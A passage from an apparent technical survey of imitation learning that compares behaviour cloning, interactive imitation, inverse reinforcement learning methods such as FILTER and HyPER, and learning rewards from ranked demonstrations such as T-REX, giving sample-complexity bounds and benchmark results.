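| Recordings and known dynamics | ST^1.5/n or T√(S/n), whichever is smaller | ST/n | 1 | 2.8 |

When a task doubles in length, a learner that has only recorded demonstrations needs four times as many of them to keep the same value gap. A learner that also knows the dynamics needs about 2.8 times as many, given plenty of data. The lower bound doesn't rule out a better method that needs only twice as many.

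The method that achieves this combines cloning with the matching used in apprenticeship learning. It copies the expert in every state where the recordings show what the expert did. In the other states, it uses the dynamics to choose actions that bring its pattern of visits close to the expert's. For experts that randomise, Rajaraman and colleagues prove no such gain from knowing the dynamics.

Being able to query the expert doesn't improve the guarantee. In the worst case, which resembles the mountain road, some states never come up in any of the *n* runs, so the expert never gives advice about them, and a wrong action there loses the rest of the reward. Queries, as in DAgger, help in tasks where the expert could recover from a mistake with little loss of reward.

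### When one policy serves every step

When a learner uses the same network at every step, as most do, the guarantee for cloning no longer has a T² factor. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this by counting mistakes per run instead of per step.

The idea is easiest to see if no candidate policy randomises and the expert's policy is one of the candidates. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The chance that *n* recordings fail to reveal any disagreement is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the recordings has

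p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

A run without disagreements loses nothing. Any other run loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, so

value gap ≤ R ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The older analysis bounds the average error rate per step, then multiplies by T to allow for compounding error. This combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. If a policy's mistakes are spread thinly over many runs, fewer recordings are needed to detect them, while mistakes concentrated in a few runs reduce performance only in those runs.

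Foster and colleagues prove the same kind of bound, with a larger constant, for cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which trains a network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is the usual way to train a network on demonstrations. Their bound also covers candidates that randomise. If a robot earns 1 point for finishing a task, however long it takes, R is 1 and the number of steps has no direct effect. If it can earn up to 1 point at every step, R equals T and the gap grows in proportion to T.

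This is consistent with the results of Rajaraman and colleagues. A learner that needs a separate table of actions for each step has T times as many entries, so ln|Π| is T times as large. Multiplying by R = T gives a factor of T² again.

The bound also shows how IRL can need fewer demonstrations than copying. |Π| is far smaller if the learner considers only policies that are best for some reward that can be described in few bits, such as the 84-bit rewards in the 128 by 128 grid. However, a planner needs the dynamics to find those policies.

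Foster and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order T/n for every set of policies. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where this limit holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can query the expert and loses at most 1 point per deviation.

The result depends on having a candidate that matches the expert exactly. It also weakens if the expert randomises, as people often do. The gap can then shrink as slowly as T/√n, so the number of demonstrations needed again quadruples when the task length doubles, unless deviating from the expert reduces performance only slightly.

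Foster and colleagues cloned trained agents on a simulated walker and an Atari game, varying the length of the runs and rescaling rewards so that the total did not grow with length. The value gap did not depend on length for the walker, and it shrank slightly as runs got longer in the Atari game. Language models are also trained with the logarithmic loss. In simplified tests of text generation, length again made little difference to performance, though the results were less clear-cut.

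### The reinforcement learning problem inside each round

Most IRL methods alternate between choosing a reward and training a policy for it, so they solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of interactions with the environment this requires can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

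In a maze that forks in two at every step and has a reward at only one exit, there are about a million exits after 20 forks and about 10¹⁵ after 50. The expert's recordings show a route to the right exit, but standard methods use them only to choose the reward function, so the policy learner still has to search the maze.

Swamy and colleagues avoid this search by starting practice runs in states taken from the recordings. One of their algorithms first places the learner where the expert was just before the last step and finds a good final action. It then moves back one step at a time, keeping the later actions fixed, so the learner has only one new action to choose at each stage.

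The number of interactions then grows as a power of T instead of exponentially, but the guarantee is still far from practical. For a task with 100 steps and two actions, keeping the loss below a tenth of the maximum takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ interactions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 10³⁰ possible action sequences.

Starting from the expert's states also brings back compounding error, because the learner gets less practice in states that follow its own mistakes. In the worst case, its loss again grows with T². It can still do better than cloning, because it learns from practice what its later actions will lead to.

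In an example by Swamy and colleagues, an agent moves along three rows and earns a point for each step in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. A learner copies the expert's first action, but its second action wrongly goes down 10 per cent of the time. Its later actions all go straight ahead, so a slip leaves it in the bottom row, and it loses 9.9 points on average over 100 steps. With practice, it would learn that moving up first loses no points, even though the expert doesn't do this, because the top row also earns points and the same slip would take it only to the middle row.

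The practical version, FILTER, can mix starts from the expert's states with ordinary starts to limit compounding error. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found good policies faster than a strong IRL baseline in four of five simulated environments. FILTER requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and a physical robot usually can't do this.

### Learning from the expert's data during practice

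*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to reset the real environment. It starts from the idea that if the learner does as well as the expert on average over the rewards chosen during training, and the method chooses those rewards well, the learner will also do about as well as the expert under the true reward. The learner therefore doesn't have to find the best policy for every reward it considers.

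The first algorithm, HyPE, trains on a mixture of the learner's own experience and the expert's recordings, so the learner sees good states without having to discover them. The second, HyPER, uses the same mixture to learn a model of the dynamics, then trains the learner inside this model, where it can start from any of the expert's states.

On simulated walking and running tasks, both algorithms reached the expert's level with fewer environment steps than the other methods. HyPER used 150,000 steps, while the methods without a learned model were given a million.

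A harder test required a four-legged robot to cross a large maze. Every earlier interactive method that Ren and colleagues tested, including FILTER, scored zero. HyPE did better but fell short of cloning, which uses no practice. It overtook cloning only when the simulator let it start from the expert's states. HyPER overtook cloning without such resets, and reached cloning's level with roughly a tenth of the practice that HyPE with resets needed. FILTER had done well on such mazes in 2023, but Ren and colleagues note that those runs also trained on the expert's data, so resets alone did not produce the result.

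Simpler uses of the expert's data help too. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the expert's runs to the learner's stored experience and labels them with high rewards. This considerably shortened the time to reach 90 per cent of the expert's performance on four simulated movement tasks. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action to estimate how valuable the expert's states are.

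Other methods remove the inner problem by learning Q and calculating a reward from the differences between successive values. Q depends on the dynamics, so these methods may fail if, for example, the demonstrations come from cars with different tyres. According to Ren and colleagues, the approach can work well for language models, because adding a word to a text always has the same effect on the state.

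### Is it worth estimating a reward?

*Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) compared cloning with two IRL methods. One was SCIRL, which Klein, Geist and colleagues designed to avoid repeated reinforcement learning (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, 2012). SCIRL estimates the feature expectations that would follow each action if the expert then took over. It looks for weights that give the expert's actions the highest scores, and the same weights define the reward. A planner has to run only once, to turn the reward into a policy.

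In theory, this detour seemed only to add errors. If a cloned policy has an error rate of ε over the expert's usual states and rewards lie between −1 and 1, Piot and colleagues prove that

value gap ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

The bound for SCIRL has a similar term, an extra term for errors in the feature expectations, and a constant that may be large. But comparing upper bounds doesn't show which method works better. With γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 1 per cent, even the bound for cloning is 200, which is the largest gap any policy could have.

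Piot and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of method on randomly generated tasks with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Cloning did quite well when every state-action pair had its own random reward. It did poorly when rewards were rare or depended only on the state, and IRL could then do much better. The probable reason is that a detailed reward makes an action's immediate effect more important, so planning ahead matters less. IRL's advantage was even clearer when the dynamics changed after the demonstrations.

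To isolate the quality of the reward, Piot and colleagues gave the planner the exact dynamics, which the cloned policy did not use. This favoured IRL in one respect. The experiments show how much a reward helps a learner that can already plan perfectly, but not whether that benefit justifies the effort of learning the dynamics.

### Why cloning does well on standard benchmarks

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that cloning performed well on the tasks researchers often use to show its weaknesses. The table gives average scores after 25 demonstrations, with the reported variation.

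| Task | Expert | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 |

Their explanation is that the experts in these benchmarks are easy to copy. Each expert is a trained network that sees the same inputs as the learner, so a similar network can reproduce its policy almost exactly, leaving very few errors to compound. Spencer and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks.

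Later comparisons support this. Swamy et al. and Ren et al. both expected cloning to match the expert on their movement tasks, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The advantages they measured on those tasks apply to disturbed environments with plenty of demonstrations, not to the ordinary benchmarks.

Real tasks are often harder because no available policy matches the expert exactly, for instance when a driver notices things that the cameras miss. Spencer and colleagues distinguish two such cases. The learner may need to query the expert if it reaches states the expert never visits. If the expert visits all of those states at least occasionally, the recordings already contain examples of what to do there, but too few of them.

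In the latter case, a simulator can replace the queries. The learner runs in the simulator to find which states it visits, then gives more weight to recordings from those states. Suppose it visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, and let ε be its error rate on the expert's states. The bound on cloning's loss is TCuε, where u is again the largest loss from a deviation. With exact weights, the bound becomes Tuε, where ε is now the weighted error rate. If T is 100, C is 10, u is 1 and both error rates are 1 per cent, the two bounds are 10 points and 1 point. Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate this gain on the standard benchmarks, because cloning left almost no room for improvement.

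### Getting past a poor expert

More demonstrations or computing power won't help a learner that matches a poor expert. Syed and Schapire's method avoids this problem, but it requires a designer who knows which features are good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) instead uses demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best.

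Their method, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each state so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If G_i and G_j are the learned totals for two runs, the model's probability that run *j* is better is

exp(G_j) / ( exp(G_i) + exp(G_j) ).

If the predicted rewards for two runs total 3 and 2, for example, the probability that the first run is better is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed ranking as probable as possible, and a reinforcement learner then optimises that reward. Ten demonstrations ranked without ties provide 45 comparisons, and T-REX obtains more by comparing parts of runs. A reward of zero everywhere cannot explain the ranking, because it gives every run the same total. Ordinary IRL has to exclude that reward by other means.

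The learner can exceed the best demonstration only if the learned reward keeps increasing as behaviour improves beyond that demonstration. Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the longest ranks highest. A reward for distance and a reward for being near the 3-metre mark both fit this ranking equally well, but the first encourages the robot to walk 10 metres, while the second makes it stop at 3. Which reward is learned depends on the features and on how the network generalises.

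According to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), policies trained with T-REX typically performed much better than the best demonstration. That paper's own method, D-REX, doesn't need a person to rank anything. It clones the demonstrator, replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, and assumes that more randomness makes a run worse. That assumption would be wrong for a cloned policy stuck against an obstacle, since a random action might free it. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) instead estimates from data how performance changes with noise, and reports an average improvement of 87.5 per cent over D-REX on three robotics tasks.

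*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) uses pairwise comparisons of imperfect demonstrations to learn a reward for a surgical robot. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with almost 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Comparisons can therefore produce a useful reward, but these figures don't measure how far the robot surpassed its demonstrators.

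*TROFI* (2025) extends T-REX to stored data. A person ranks a sample of the recorded runs, and a reward function learned from those rankings labels every state in the collection. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the labelled data without new practice, which removes one of the main drawbacks of IRL. But the stored data must be varied enough for the algorithm to learn how to improve.

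### What each approach needs

| Approach | Dynamics or simulator | Expert's help after the first recordings | Features | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not needed | None | No list needed | One round of supervised learning |
| Interactive imitation, such as DAgger | A chance to run the learner | Actions for the states that the learner visits | No list needed | Supervised learning in every round |
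| IRL and apprenticeship learning | A model, a simulator or practice in the environment | None | A list, or a network that learns them | Usually reinforcement learning in every round |
| Ranked demonstrations | Practice, or a varied set of stored runs | A ranking, unless noise supplies one | A list, or a network that learns them | One round of reward learning, then reinforcement learning |

Cloning takes the least effort to try, and the other approaches may be unnecessary if its value gap in trial runs is low. If the cloned policy fails in states that the recordings hardly cover, DAgger is practical when an expert can label those states, while a good simulator favours IRL.

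Among the faster IRL methods, Ren and colleagues also recommend FILTER if the simulator can start from any state, and add that it can work even when the demonstrations don't record actions. They suggest HyPER for a robot whose dynamics are easy to model, especially one with several tasks in the same kitchen, because HyPER can reuse the model for each new reward. HyPE needs neither resets nor a model, but its guarantee of efficiency relies on stronger assumptions about the task.
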